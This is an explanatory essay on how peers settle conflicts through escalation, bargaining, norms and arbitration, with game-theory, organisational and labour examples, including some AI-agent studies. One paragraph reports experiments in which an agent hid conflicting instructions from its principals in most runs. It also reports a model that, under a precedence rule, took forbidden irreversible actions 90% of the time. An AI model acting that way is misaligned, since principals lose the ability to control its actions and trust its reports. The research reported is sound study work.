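# How peer agents settle conflicts: escalation to a shared principal, bargaining and emergent norms

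## What a conflict between peers is, and three ways to settle it

Peer agents are people, organisations or AI systems that must share something and have no authority over one another. Examples include two departments of a firm, two neighbouring ranchers, and two AI agents running on the same computer. Peers are in conflict when they want things that cannot all happen. Neither can order the other to give way, so a settlement has to come from someone with authority over both, a deal between them, or a rule of conduct that developed from their earlier dealings.

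### One machine, one hour

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have a job that needs the same machine between two and three o'clock. The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026) face this problem when they bid against each other for time on a shared computing cluster. A and B can each insist on the hour or yield it. An agent that has the machine to itself gains 6. An agent that yields runs its job later, when the result is worth only 2. If both insist, both jobs crash and each agent loses 2 in wasted work. If both yield, the machine stands idle and both jobs run late. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

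| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −2, −2 | 6, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 6 | 2, 2 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither agent gains by changing course alone (a Nash equilibrium). In one, A insists and B yields. A would get 2 instead of 6 by yielding, and B would get −2 instead of 2 by insisting. In the other, the roles are reversed. The payoffs in each add up to 8, more than in any other outcome, so A and B agree that one of them should take the hour and disagree only about which one.

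All of this depends on a clash being worse than yielding. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) illustrates this with two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a poor one, and who split the catch if they pick the same spot. If the good spot is worth 3 and the poor one 2, sharing the good spot brings each of them 1.5, so one does better to go elsewhere, and the game has the same two lopsided outcomes as the machine hour. If the good spot is worth 5, sharing it brings each of them 2.5, which is more than the poor spot offers, so both go there whatever the other does and the poor spot goes unused.

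A and B may have to choose with no way to settle the matter beforehand. The table has one more equilibrium, in which each insists with probability one half. Insisting then brings 6 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 2, the same as yielding. The agents clash in a quarter of cases and leave the machine idle in another quarter, and on average they do no better than if both had always yielded. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite laboratory experiments in which people who played such games and met only once failed to coordinate as much as 60% of the time.

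### A ruling, a deal and a habit

Suppose A and B work for the same manager. They describe their jobs, the manager gives the hour to B, and the payoffs are 2 and 6. The manager is their shared principal. A principal is the person or body an agent acts for and takes instructions from, and a shared principal has authority over all the parties to a dispute. An AI agent can have several principals at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products.

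Escalation here means handing a dispute to a shared principal, or to a third party with the power to decide it, rather than a quarrel getting worse. An arbitrator is a third party whose decision binds the parties.

Escalation works only if A and B can reach the manager before two o'clock and the manager knows enough to choose well. Suppose the hour is really worth 10 to B and still 6 to A. The total is then 12 if B gets the hour and 8 if A does. A manager who cannot see these values has to ask, which gives both agents a reason to call their job urgent. Wrongly choosing A lowers the total by 4, and even the right choice leaves A with 2 and no compensation.

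A deal can do better in that respect. In the original table, A can offer B a side payment of 2 to step aside, which leaves each with 4. This is bargaining, in which the parties exchange offers until they agree or give up. Bargaining that ends without agreement is an impasse, and what each party then gets is its disagreement point. If failed talks would leave the machine idle, the disagreement point is 2 for each agent, and a deal creates 4 more for them to divide.

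The price depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if talks fail. Suppose A booked the hour first and keeps it if there is no deal. A loses 4 by giving up the hour and B gains 8 by getting it, so any price between 4 and 8 leaves both better off. Formal bargaining theory tries to predict where in that range they will settle. The hour goes to the agent that values it more, and no manager has to find out what it is worth to each of them.

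For this, the agents need a channel for offers, something to pay with, and a reason to believe each other. If B pays in advance, A may take the money and insist anyway, and if B promises to pay afterwards, A has to trust the promise. If the agents cannot find a deal themselves, they may call in a mediator, a third party who can propose settlements but not impose them. A mediator may help them see which prices would suit both, but cannot make either agent keep its word.

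If the same clash comes up every day, A and B can take turns. A has the machine on Monday and B on Tuesday, and each averages 4 a day, as much as the side payment gave them. This turn-taking is a norm, a shared rule of conduct that the parties themselves maintain through expectation, reputation or sanction. It is also a convention, a norm that each party wants to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road. Conventions need no explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's classic example of two men in a rowing boat who come to row in time because otherwise neither gets anywhere.

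A rotation can start without any discussion. In Lau and Mui's model, each player picks at random until their choices differ. From then on, each does what the other did in the previous round, so they strictly alternate. If A and B each toss a coin, their choices differ half the time, so the rotation takes two rounds on average to set up, and some jobs may crash before then. If either player breaks the rotation, both go back to picking at random. Lau and Mui show that with payoffs like those of the machine hour, this arrangement can hold however little the players care about the future. But if a clash has a higher payoff than yielding, the players must also be patient enough.

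Fishermen in Turkey rotate fishing spots, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have rotated irrigation water. According to Romero and Zhang, one group of experimenters found turn-taking in more than 80% of repeated laboratory games with symmetric payoffs. Their own experiment, in which 144 people played long series of rounds, shows that this symmetry matters. For most of the session, one player's prize was larger than the other's, and when the prizes were unequal, fewer than half of the cases ended in successful coordination. If one prize is worth twice the other, the players could always favour the bigger prize (the highest total), alternate (equal opportunity), or give the disadvantaged player two turns for every one (equal payoffs). Each rule can be defended as fair or sensible, so players who follow different rules can clash.

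Norms also need repeated dealings and some memory of them. It helps if the parties can watch each other. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, found that pairs who could react to each other's movements reached fairer and more efficient outcomes than pairs who had to choose simultaneously. Simple learning programs do badly at taking turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, had two to ten of them compete repeatedly for a single prize. The programs did worse than agents that moved at random on every measure of rotation, yet a standard fairness score was often above 0.9. Such a score can be high because the agents' totals even out over a long period, even if one agent wins for long stretches while the rest wait.

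Language models also used to be poor at taking turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern of a partner that simply alternated, although it did better when the researchers first asked it to predict the partner's next move.

Recent models can often settle a contested claim without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid, each with its own copy of the same language model. When several robots wanted the same goal, each copy named the robot that should have it, without consulting the others. Across 8,511 conflicts, the copies agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time for five of the seven models tested, and the lowest rate was 61%. With every model, the teams also finished sooner, on average,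 than under a fixed rule that favoured the lowest-numbered robot.

But all the robots in a conflict received the same payoff, so losing left no robot worse off than the others. That is an easier problem than the machine hour. The copies were also identical, which made it easier to guess what the others would choose, an advantage that strangers can't count on. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents with no shared history and found that smaller models that reasoned for longer were more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner held it too. Larger models did better with more reasoning on one of the study's games, so the weakness may be shrinking.

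### Resources, instructions and facts

The conflict over the machine hour is about a resource, which the parties can divide, trade or rotate. They can therefore settle it by escalation, bargaining or a norm. Two other kinds of conflict leave fewer options.

Suppose A's principal has told A to keep the machine running overnight, and B's principal has told B to shut it down at six. The agents have incompatible instructions, and they can bargain only over what those instructions leave open, because neither has the right to trade away its principal's order. Taking turns would mean disobeying one principal each night. The natural solution is to escalate to someone who can withdraw one of the instructions. If they can't, they need a rule, fixed in advance, for which instruction takes precedence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for builders of AI agents, recommends explicit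 priority rules for agents with overlapping roles, or a separate agent whose only job is to arbitrate.

The experiments in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) give some idea of what happens without such a rule. The researchers gave an agent contradictory directives from two sources of equal standing, its stored memory and a written procedure known as a skill. Over 1,383 runs with three models, there was no consistent order of precedence. The agent followed the skill anywhere from 28% to 97% of the time, and the result often depended on which text came first. In 89% of runs, the agent disclosed nothing about the conflict. An explicit precedence rule improved obedience in the stronger models, but it also led one model that had consistently refused to take forbidden, irreversible actions to take them 90% of the time. These conflicts arose inside a single agent, so they are only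 a partial guide to disputes between two. In both cases, though, if the conflict isn't disclosed, the principal whose instruction was overridden doesn't find out.

Splitting the difference is useless when the conflict is over facts. If A believes that B's job will overheat the machine and B believes it won't, only one of them is right. Both would rather know which, so somebody should run a test.

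Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out and tests a theory that the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker built on this distinction in 1978. In what they called a cognitive conflict, the correct answer benefits everyone. In a conflict of interest, any solution favours one side at the other's expense. They recommended that a neutral investigator gather the evidence and decide cognitive conflicts. For conflicts of interest, they preferred that the parties present their own evidence to a third party, who then rules. People tend to find that procedure fairer, but it allows bias. In one experiment, participants who acted as advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. Neutral investigators have a different bias. In another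 experiment, their judgements followed the outcomes of similar earlier cases, while the judgements of deciders who heard from two advocates did not.

Thibaut and Walker proposed settling mixed disputes in two stages, first the facts and then the shares. They thought such disputes were rare and treated all legal cases as conflicts of interest, but Sevier's experiments suggest otherwise. Members of the public saw a murder case with an unknown culprit as mostly a question of truth. They also saw the liability phase of a trial as a matter of truth and the punishment phase as a matter of just allocation. The dispute over the machine hour is also mixed, because it involves both a fact (how long B's job will take) and a question of shares (who goes first). A manager who asks A and B to argue both at once will probably get a biased estimate of how long the job will take.

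### Who stands above the parties

Whether agents can escalate a conflict depends on whom they answer to. Agents in one firm usually share a principal somewhere up the hierarchy. If A and B belong to different companies, their principals are also peers, so escalation only passes the dispute to the principals unless the companies have agreed on an arbitrator. The principals may also want their agents to keep their aims confidential, which is a condition of the power-grid negotiations in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026).

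Some peers have no principal, or none who can answer in time. A manager who is asleep when the jobs collide at two in the morning can't settle the conflict for A and B. The manager can still decide in advance by leaving a precedence rule. A and B can consult the rule immediately, but when writing it, the manager has to guess which conflicts will come up.

### Four questions

Settlements as unlike as a manager's ruling and a rancher's custom become comparable if one puts the same four questions to each of them.

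The person who formally decides a conflict may not be the one who decides it in practice. A manager who always approves whatever A and B have already agreed has left the decision to them, and a mediator is close to being an arbitrator if nobody dares to refuse the mediator's proposals.

Settling a conflict can use up the manager's time or hours of haggling. Jobs can also crash before a rotation takes hold, and value is lost when the hour goes to the wrong agent. A norm may waste a lot while it is being established and almost nothing afterwards, whereas each new escalation takes up the manager's time again.

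Each of the three methods can fail. A ruling from the principal can come too late or rest on false reports. Bargaining can end without agreement, or in a promise that one side breaks. A norm can break down when a newcomer doesn't know it, or when A's jobs become so much more valuable than B's that taking equal turns no longer seems fair to A.

A settlement can also affect people outside the dispute. A and B could agree to share the afternoon and push a third agent's job to the next day. Both would consider that a success, but the customers waiting for the third job had no part in the talks. If the side payment comes out of a principal's budget, that principal had no part in them either.

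## Departments of one firm and their common manager

Suppose the sales department of a plastics company wants the factory to interrupt a long production run for a rush order that would earn $30,000 in profit. The production department refuses, because a stoppage counts against its budget. If the two department heads can't agree, the dispute goes up the hierarchy to the first manager with authority over both. That manager hears the case and decides, and both departments must comply.

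How far up a dispute has to go depends on how the firm groups its departments. In a firm with 25 departments, five under each of five directors who report to a chief executive, any one department shares its director with only 4 of the other 24. If disputes broke out between departments at random, five in six would go to the chief executive. Firms can avoid much of this by putting departments that often clash under the same director. Many large American companies did something similar in the twentieth century when they reorganised into product divisions, each with its own factory and sales force, so that a quarrel between the two over a rush order needed to go no higher than the head of the division.

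Most clashes never reach a manager, because a rule already covers them. The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, described hierarchy as a way to process the exceptions. Rules handle the situations a firm can foresee, and employees refer the rest to the level where someone can see the effects on every department involved. This happens more often when the work is less predictable. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, similarly argues that once a firm has good routines, the chief role of its management is to deal with exceptions.

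The manager's decision is more final than most decisions between separate companies. A buyer can sue an outside supplier for delivering late, but if one division of a firm delivers late to another, American courts will generally refuse to hear the case unless someone can show fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, called this the law of forbearance and wrote that it makes the firm "its own final court of ultimate appeal". He gave two reasons for it. First, the people inside the firm know far more about the dispute than they could explain to a judge at reasonable cost. Second, if the losing division could appeal to a court, the manager's ruling would be little more than advice.

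Williamson also used this difference to explain why some peers have a common manager. Two companies that trade standard goods can each find another partner, so they have little need for a common manager. But if one company has built a plant that is useful only to the other, neither can leave without a loss, and each can hold out for better terms when circumstances change in a way their contract didn't cover. Under common ownership, a manager settles the matter instead of the two sides haggling. According to Williamson, researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results. Those tests mostly examine which activities firms bring in-house, and provide much less evidence on whether managers then settle disputes well.

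The department that lost also has to carry out the binding ruling. Production can stop the run as ordered and then work slowly on the rush order. Williamson makes the related point that when a customer has bought a supplier and the supplier's staff stop taking proper care of the equipment, the owner finds out late and can hardly prove it.

### The queue for a ruling

Galbraith's main worry was that exceptions would overwhelm the people who had to deal with them. Queueing theory shows how quickly this can happen. In the simplest model, disputes arrive at random, each takes an unpredictable amount of the manager's time, and the manager handles them one by one. The average time from the arrival of a dispute to the ruling is then

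average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of disputes the manager could settle in a day with no breaks between them. For a manager with a capacity of 10, the formula gives these results:

| Disputes arriving per day | Share of the manager's time taken up | Average days to a ruling | Average number of open disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
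| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |

The manager keeps up in all three cases, yet a dispute takes ten times as long to settle at 9.5 arrivals a day as at 5. This is because several disputes sometimes arrive at once, and a manager who is busy 95% of the time has few free hours to clear the backlog. Raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 a day, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the wait. At 10 a day, the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing. Software teams face the same problem when a single AI agent has to approve every change to a shared codebase.

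In practice the manager will act before the backlog gets that long, for example by giving each case less thought or taking urgent disputes first. Taking urgent disputes first makes the others wait even longer.

Galbraith listed four ways for a firm to cope, and the rush order illustrates each. The firm can build slack into its plans, for instance by holding enough finished stock to fill the order without stopping the run. It can make units self-contained, so that the people who sell a product have their own production line and no conflict with another department over it. It can invest in information systems that let the manager see the state of every run and decide faster. Or it can create what Galbraith called lateral relations, which range from a phone call between the two department heads to a permanent coordinator and settle the matter without sending it to the manager.

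All four cost money. Stock ties up cash, and a second production line may stand idle for half the week. But Galbraith argued that a firm can't avoid the choice, because if it does nothing, it gets slack anyway, as missed deadlines and overspent budgets.

### What the manager doesn't know

Even a manager with plenty of time may rule badly without facts that people on the factory floor know. Suppose a rush order is worth $30,000 but requires a stoppage, which costs $10,000 on most days and $50,000 on one day in four, when a batch is at a delicate stage. A manager who knows only the average cost, $20,000, will approve every order, for an average gain of $10,000. The shift supervisor knows which days are bad, and someone with that knowledge would approve orders only on the other days, gaining $20,000 three times out of four, or $15,000 on average. The manager's lack of this knowledge costs the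 firm an average of $5,000 per order.

The supervisor can tell the manager about the batch, but the message may pass through two or three people who each shorten it, and the manager may hear only that production opposes the stoppage. The manager also has reason to be sceptical. If production bears the cost of every stoppage and gets none of the profit from rush orders, it will want to describe every batch as delicate, and the manager learns to discount such warnings even when they are true.

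One remedy is to change what the departments gain from the outcome. OpenStax's *Resolving Conflict in Organizations*, a textbook chapter, suggests rewarding groups for what they contribute to the whole company's objectives, so that they look for solutions acceptable to all. If production's bonus rose and fell with the company's total profit, it would want to fill the order on good days and have no reason to lie about bad ones. The drawback is that such a bonus depends very little on how well any one department does its own job.

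The departments could also strike a deal without the manager knowing the true costs, as with the machine hour. On a good day, any internal payment between $10,000 and $30,000 would leave both better off, but on a bad day no payment would. Production may still exaggerate its costs to get a higher price. What each side will accept also depends on how it expects the manager to rule if they fail to agree, as in pay disputes that can go to an arbitrator.

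The best-known evidence on where firms should settle such disputes comes from Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967). They compared ten American companies or divisions, of which six made plastics, two packaged foods and two containers. Their measures of performance included changes in sales and profits over five years and the share of sales from new products. They used interviews and questionnaires to record how much the departments differed in goals, time horizons, personal style and formality, and how well each pair worked together.

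They asked managers how well a series of proverbs described the way people in their organisation handled conflict. The proverbs represented three approaches. In confrontation, people discuss the disagreement openly and work through it until they find an answer. In forcing, the side with more power gets its way. In smoothing, people play the disagreement down to keep relations pleasant. The better performers in all three industries relied more on confrontation than the weaker ones did.

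The firms settled disputes at different levels. Plastics companies depended on a stream of new products, and researchers, engineers and sales staff each held part of the knowledge needed to develop them. In the most successful ones, managers well below the top settled most conflicts between departments, with help from a separate department whose only job was coordination. Its members had influence mainly because others considered them knowledgeable. Container makers sold a standard product, and their disputes were mostly about scheduling and delivery. Senior managers had the facts they needed to decide such matters, and the more successful of the two firms settled them near the top. The successful food company fell in between, with individual coordinators and temporary teams.

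This fits the example of the delicate batch. A ruling from senior managers works well when they have the necessary information, but a dispute that depends on local facts is better settled nearer the factory floor. The podcast Talking About Organizations places Lawrence and Lorsch's work in the contingency school, which holds that the best structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances.

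The sample of ten organisations was small, though, and included only two from the food industry and two from the container industry. The study also can't show whether open problem-solving raises profits or whether departments find it easier to be open with one another when profits are high. The measures of conflict and cooperation both came from managers, who may have described their firm more favourably if it was doing well. Later researchers questioned the measure of each firm's environmental uncertainty, which also rested on managers' impressions. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973) found that scores on that scale were only weakly related to the actual volatility of firms' markets and earnings.

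### Lobbying

When a manager can decide a dispute, people put time and effort into swaying the decision. Economists call these efforts influence activities. A division head may lobby headquarters for a larger budget, and an employee who wants a promotion may look for an outside offer just to show it to the boss. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, treat influence activities as the counterpart of haggling in a market. Peers who have a common manager with the power to intervene waste effort on influencing the manager instead of on bargaining with each other.

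A contest model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock illustrates how large the waste can be. Suppose two departments want the same empty office, which is worth 8 to either of them. Each can spend time lobbying, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If both spend nothing and the manager tosses a coin, each gets 4 on average. But either could then win for certain with a tiny effort, so both have a reason to lobby. Effort rises until each spends 2, when neither would gain by spending more or less. Each still wins half the time, but its average gain has fallen from 4 to 2. Lobbying has used up half the value of the office without changing either department's chance of getting it.

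The manager can't refuse to listen, because the people who lobby are often the only ones with the facts. The supervisor who knows about the delicate batch works for the department that wants to avoid a stoppage. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, therefore recommends that firms limit managers' discretion selectively. Fixed rules best suit decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected but very little to the organisation. For example, a rule that gives the empty office to the department with the longest tenure may not be ideal, but it leaves nothing to lobby for. But a bad decision about the rush order costs the firm thousands of dollars, so it may be worth putting up with some lobbying to get a better one.

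Departments may not believe a manager who promises to stay out of such matters. Williamson, discussing the limits to the size of firms, considers an owner who buys a supplier and promises to interfere only when doing so would bring a net benefit. The owner has the power to break that promise and can describe events in whatever way justifies breaking it. A manager who announces that the seniority rule will decide who gets the office faces the same problem. As long as the manager could make an exception, a department may think it worth asking for one.

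### Going to the manager together

Disputes often reach a manager through one side only. The head of sales mentions the rush order to the director over lunch, the director agrees that it sounds important, and production learns of the dispute when it is told to stop the run. Production resents that the director heard only sales' side, and next time its head will try to get to the director first. If the two departments have different bosses, each boss may hear a different story and side with their own department, so the bosses end up in the dispute too.

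Jeff Weiss and Jonathan Hughes (2005), two consultants, proposed joint escalation as a remedy in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Want Collaboration?*. Under this rule, employees may take a disagreement to their superiors only together. They jointly describe the problem, the solutions they have considered and why they couldn't agree on one. A manager who gets a one-sided complaint sends the employee back to fetch the other party. If the two sides report to different bosses, those bosses are expected to work the problem out with each other before it goes any higher.

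The rule could help with each of the failures described so far. A manager who hears both departments at once can ask production about the batch while sales is there to challenge the answer. Advocates tend to leave out facts that hurt their own side, as in Sevier's experiments, and an opponent who is present has a reason to supply them. Private lobbying becomes harder, although both sides can still spend days preparing their cases. Neither department has to wonder what the other has said about it, also because both are present.

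Joint escalation may also shorten the queue. Weiss and Hughes report that companies with such a rule often see fewer disputes go up the hierarchy, presumably because two people who have to write up their disagreement together sometimes settle it in the process. If one dispute in ten disappeared, the busy manager in the table would receive 8.55 a day instead of 9.5, and the average wait would fall from two days to about 0.7. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the disputes people can settle themselves tend to be the easy ones, and the rest would take the manager longer on average.

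The evidence for joint escalation is thin. Weiss and Hughes drew on their experience with companies and illustrated their advice with examples, but they did not compare similar teams with and without the rule. Companies that adopt it may also train their staff in handling disagreements or set clearer priorities, both of which the article recommends too, so an improvement could have come from any of these changes. Lawrence and Lorsch didn't study the rule, but their results lend it some indirect support, since joint escalation makes it harder to smooth over a conflict or win it through a friendly boss.

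Joint escalation also has predictable weaknesses. Two departments can cooperate at the firm's expense, for example by agreeing to tell the manager that the only solution is a bigger budget for both. The rule is unsuitable for complaints about misconduct, where an employee may need to speak to a superior alone. A department that prefers the status quo can also block a decision by delaying the joint account. In the rush order example, production can get its way by stalling until the customer goes elsewhere. A firm that requires joint escalation therefore needs a deadline after which either side can go to the manager alone.

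## Pay disputes that can go to an arbitrator

An employer and a union have no common manager who can settle a pay dispute. They bargain, and if the talks fail, the workers can usually strike until one side gives in. Many governments bar police officers and firefighters from striking because it would endanger the public. In about twenty American jurisdictions, when a city and a police or firefighters' union can't agree on a new contract, an arbitrator hears both sides and sets the terms.

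New York's Taylor Law of 1967 banned strikes by public employees but offered them only mediation and non-binding recommendations, according to *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009). Nearly forty public-sector strikes followed within two years. In 1974 the legislature added compulsory arbitration for police and firefighters, at first as a three-year experiment. The experts who designed the original law had advised against compulsory arbitration. The Empire Center, a critic of the system, quotes their warning that the parties would be tempted "simply to disagree and let the arbitrator decide".

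### Where a bargain settles

An example without an arbitrator makes it easier to see what one changes. A bus company would lose money at any hourly wage above $30, and its drivers could earn $20 elsewhere. If talks fail, the drivers leave and the company closes the route. Both sides would be better off agreeing on any wage between $20 and $30, so they have $10 an hour to divide.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the division. He set four conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other deal should be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions should gain equally. The units used to measure each side's satisfaction shouldn't affect the deal, and neither should removing options the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains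 over their disagreement points. At a wage of $23, the drivers gain 3 and the company 7, for a product of 21. At $25, each gains 5, and the product reaches its maximum of 25.

Under this rule, a good fallback helps a side even if it never uses it. If another company offers the drivers $24, the range shrinks to between $24 and $30 and the predicted wage rises to $27. Fear of losing the deal weakens a side's position. If the drivers' satisfaction grows only with the square root of their gain, because the first extra dollars matter most to them, the predicted wage falls from $25 to about $23.33.

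Nash's rule leaves out the haggling. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable to them. Suppose each round reduces the value of the drivers' share by 10%, because they have few savings, and the company's by 5%. Each side will accept an offer if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making its own offer a round later. The drivers must therefore offer the company 95% of what it would get as the proposer, and the company must offer the drivers 90% of what they would get as the proposer.

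Only one pair of shares meets both conditions. The drivers get about 34% of the $10 if they make the first offer and 31% if the company does, so the wage is $23.45 or $23.10. If the drivers could wait as easily as the company, the wage would be within 13 cents of $25, whoever made the first offer. In this example, patience affects the wage much more than moving first does. People don't follow the model exactly, though. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which delay cost one player more than the other, found that learning and fairness also affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unequal offers.

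### Deals that fail although both sides would gain

In these two theories, the drivers and the company always reach a deal because each knows the other's position. In practice, the drivers may not know whether the company can afford $30 or only $26, and the company may not know whether the drivers would leave at $20 or $24. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that such private information generally prevents some deals that would benefit both sides, whatever procedure the parties use.

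Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows only what the object is worth to them. An ideal procedure would have four properties: both sides would do best by being honest, neither would expect to lose by taking part, no outsider would have to put in money, and the object would change hands whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller did. No procedure has all four if the possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance which side values the object more.

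In a simple example of the problem, a buyer and a seller each value an object at an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote their true values, they would make every useful trade. But a buyer who writes a slightly lower price pays less in each trade that still happens and loses only trades that would have brought almost no gain. The seller has the same reason to ask for more. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 writes 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 writes 0.52. They don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

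In that equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theory implies that no procedure can do better on average in this case. If every useful trade went through, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. With the 1/4 threshold, it is 9/64, or about 0.141, which is 84% as much. The threshold blocks about 44% of the useful trades, those with the least to gain.

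An outsider could prevent this loss by subsidizing trades. If the buyer pays whatever value the seller states, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer states, neither can improve the price by lying. But the outsider then has to cover the difference on every trade, which equals the entire gain from that trade. Without a subsidy, the loss can exceed the 16% in this example. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gain, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed in every case. Researchers had previously known only that the guaranteed fraction lay between 0.317 and 0.736.

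Compulsory arbitration removes one of the theorem's conditions, since neither side can walk away. The two sides can still fail to agree on a wage, but then the arbitrator sets one and the police keep working.

### When a settlement beats arbitration

When a pay dispute can go to an arbitrator, the disagreement point is what each side expects to get from arbitration. Going to arbitration costs a city and its police union the equivalent of $1 an hour each in fees, staff time and delay. If both expect an award of $23, the union expects to net $22 and the city expects to spend $24. Both would do better to agree on any wage between $22 and $24, and Nash's rule gives $23, the same as the expected award.

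Now suppose the union expects $25 from arbitration and the city expects $21. The union won't accept less than $24, which is what it expects to have left after paying for arbitration. The city won't pay more than $22. No wage satisfies both, even though arbitration will cost them $2 between them.

In general, the union will take no less than its expected award minus its cost, and the city will pay no more than its own expected award plus its cost. A settlement exists only if the union's minimum is no higher than the city's maximum, which means that

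union's expected award − city's expected award ≤ union's cost + city's cost

The two sides can settle only if the gap in their expectations is no larger than the joint cost. In the first case the gap was $0, and in the second it was $4 against a joint cost of $2. If the union expected $24 and the city $22, the gap would equal the joint cost, and a wage of exactly $23 would be the only one acceptable to both.

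Uncertainty is a cost to parties that dislike risk. A union that sees an even chance of $21 or $25 expects $23 on average, but if it would accept a certain $22.50 instead, the risk costs it 50 cents. People who enjoy a gamble would want more than the average to give it up. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, give the example of two bargainers dividing 100 chips who each value their chance with the arbitrator at 51. No division can give both of them 51, so they have no reason to settle.

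The rule also explains how an arbitrator can make agreement less likely. If a strike would cost each side $5, the parties can settle despite a gap of up to $10, but if arbitration would cost each side $1, they can settle only when the gap is $2 or less. Arbitration can also cost the parties more in the long run if they use it often enough. Strikes that cost the two sides a combined $10 and happen in 5% of negotiations cost an average of 50 cents per negotiation, while arbitration that costs them $2 and happens in 30% costs an average of 60 cents. This comparison leaves out the public, which would suffer most from a police strike and which arbitration is meant to protect.

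### Free rulings and final offers

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may set any wage. Critics feared that arbitrators would simply split the difference between the two sides' last positions. If the union's last demand is $26 and the city's last offer is $22, the award would be $24, and a union that demanded $28 instead would get $25. Each dollar that either side conceded in negotiations would move the award 50 cents in the other side's favor. Negotiators call the resulting reluctance to compromise the chilling effect.

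In 1966, Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the arbitrator thinks $24 is fair, a city that offers $23 beats a union that demands $25.50, because the city's offer is closer. Stevens expected each side to try to make the more reasonable offer, until they met in the middle and no longer needed the arbitrator. Several American states adopted the procedure for public employees. According to IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, the highest-profile use of final-offer arbitration is in Major League Baseball's salary disputes, and Canada has used it for disputes over transport rates and fish prices.

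Later theory cast doubt on whether the offers would meet. Suppose both sides believe the arbitrator's idea of a fair wage follows a bell curve centered on $23, with about a two-in-three chance of falling within a dollar of it. In equilibrium, the union then asks for about $24.25 and the employer offers about $21.75, leaving them $2.50 apart, and each side wins half the time. If the union asks for 10 cents more, it gains 5 cents on average from the half of cases it wins. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by 5 cents, which turns about 2% of cases from wins into losses. Each of those losses costs the union $2.50, or 5 cents on average across all cases, which cancels the gain.

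The premise that arbitrators split the difference is doubtful too. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, cites a point Henry Farber made in 1981. If both sides expect an award of about $23 and place their last positions on either side of it, the award will fall near the middle even if the arbitrator ignores those positions.

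### Tests in the laboratory

Cities that use different procedures also differ in their budgets, unions and laws, so several economists have compared the procedures in experiments. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, published in *Econometrica* in 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had pairs of people bargain over how to divide a sum of money. They could revise their offers until the offers matched or time ran out. At first there was no arbitrator, and both people got nothing if they failed to agree. Later, every pair bargained with an arbitrator.

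A random draw took the place of an arbitrator. The experimenters used the same spread of "fair" awards for each procedure, so the underlying uncertainty was the same. In the conventional version, participants saw a list of 100 past awards to form their expectations from.

Disputes were much rarer when no arbitrator was available. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, contrary to Stevens's prediction. In conventional arbitration, disputes were rarer when awards varied more, as expected if people dislike risk. Bolton and Katok found that introducing arbitration increased disputes by similar amounts in their experiment, in which pairs divided 100 chips worth 24 cents each.

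Their experiment also tests the joint-cost rule. Four groups of 26 or 27 pairs bargained for six rounds in which a dispute left both sides with nothing, then for six more with an arbitrator. The groups differed only in the average size and spread of the arbitrator's awards.

| Average award to the two players | Average joint loss from a dispute | Dispute rate before the arbitrator | Dispute rate with the arbitrator |
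|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 and 40 chips | 20 chips | 12% | 22% |
| About 45 and 45 chips | 10 chips | 20% | 40% |
| 50 and 50 chips | None, only risk | 13% | 44% |
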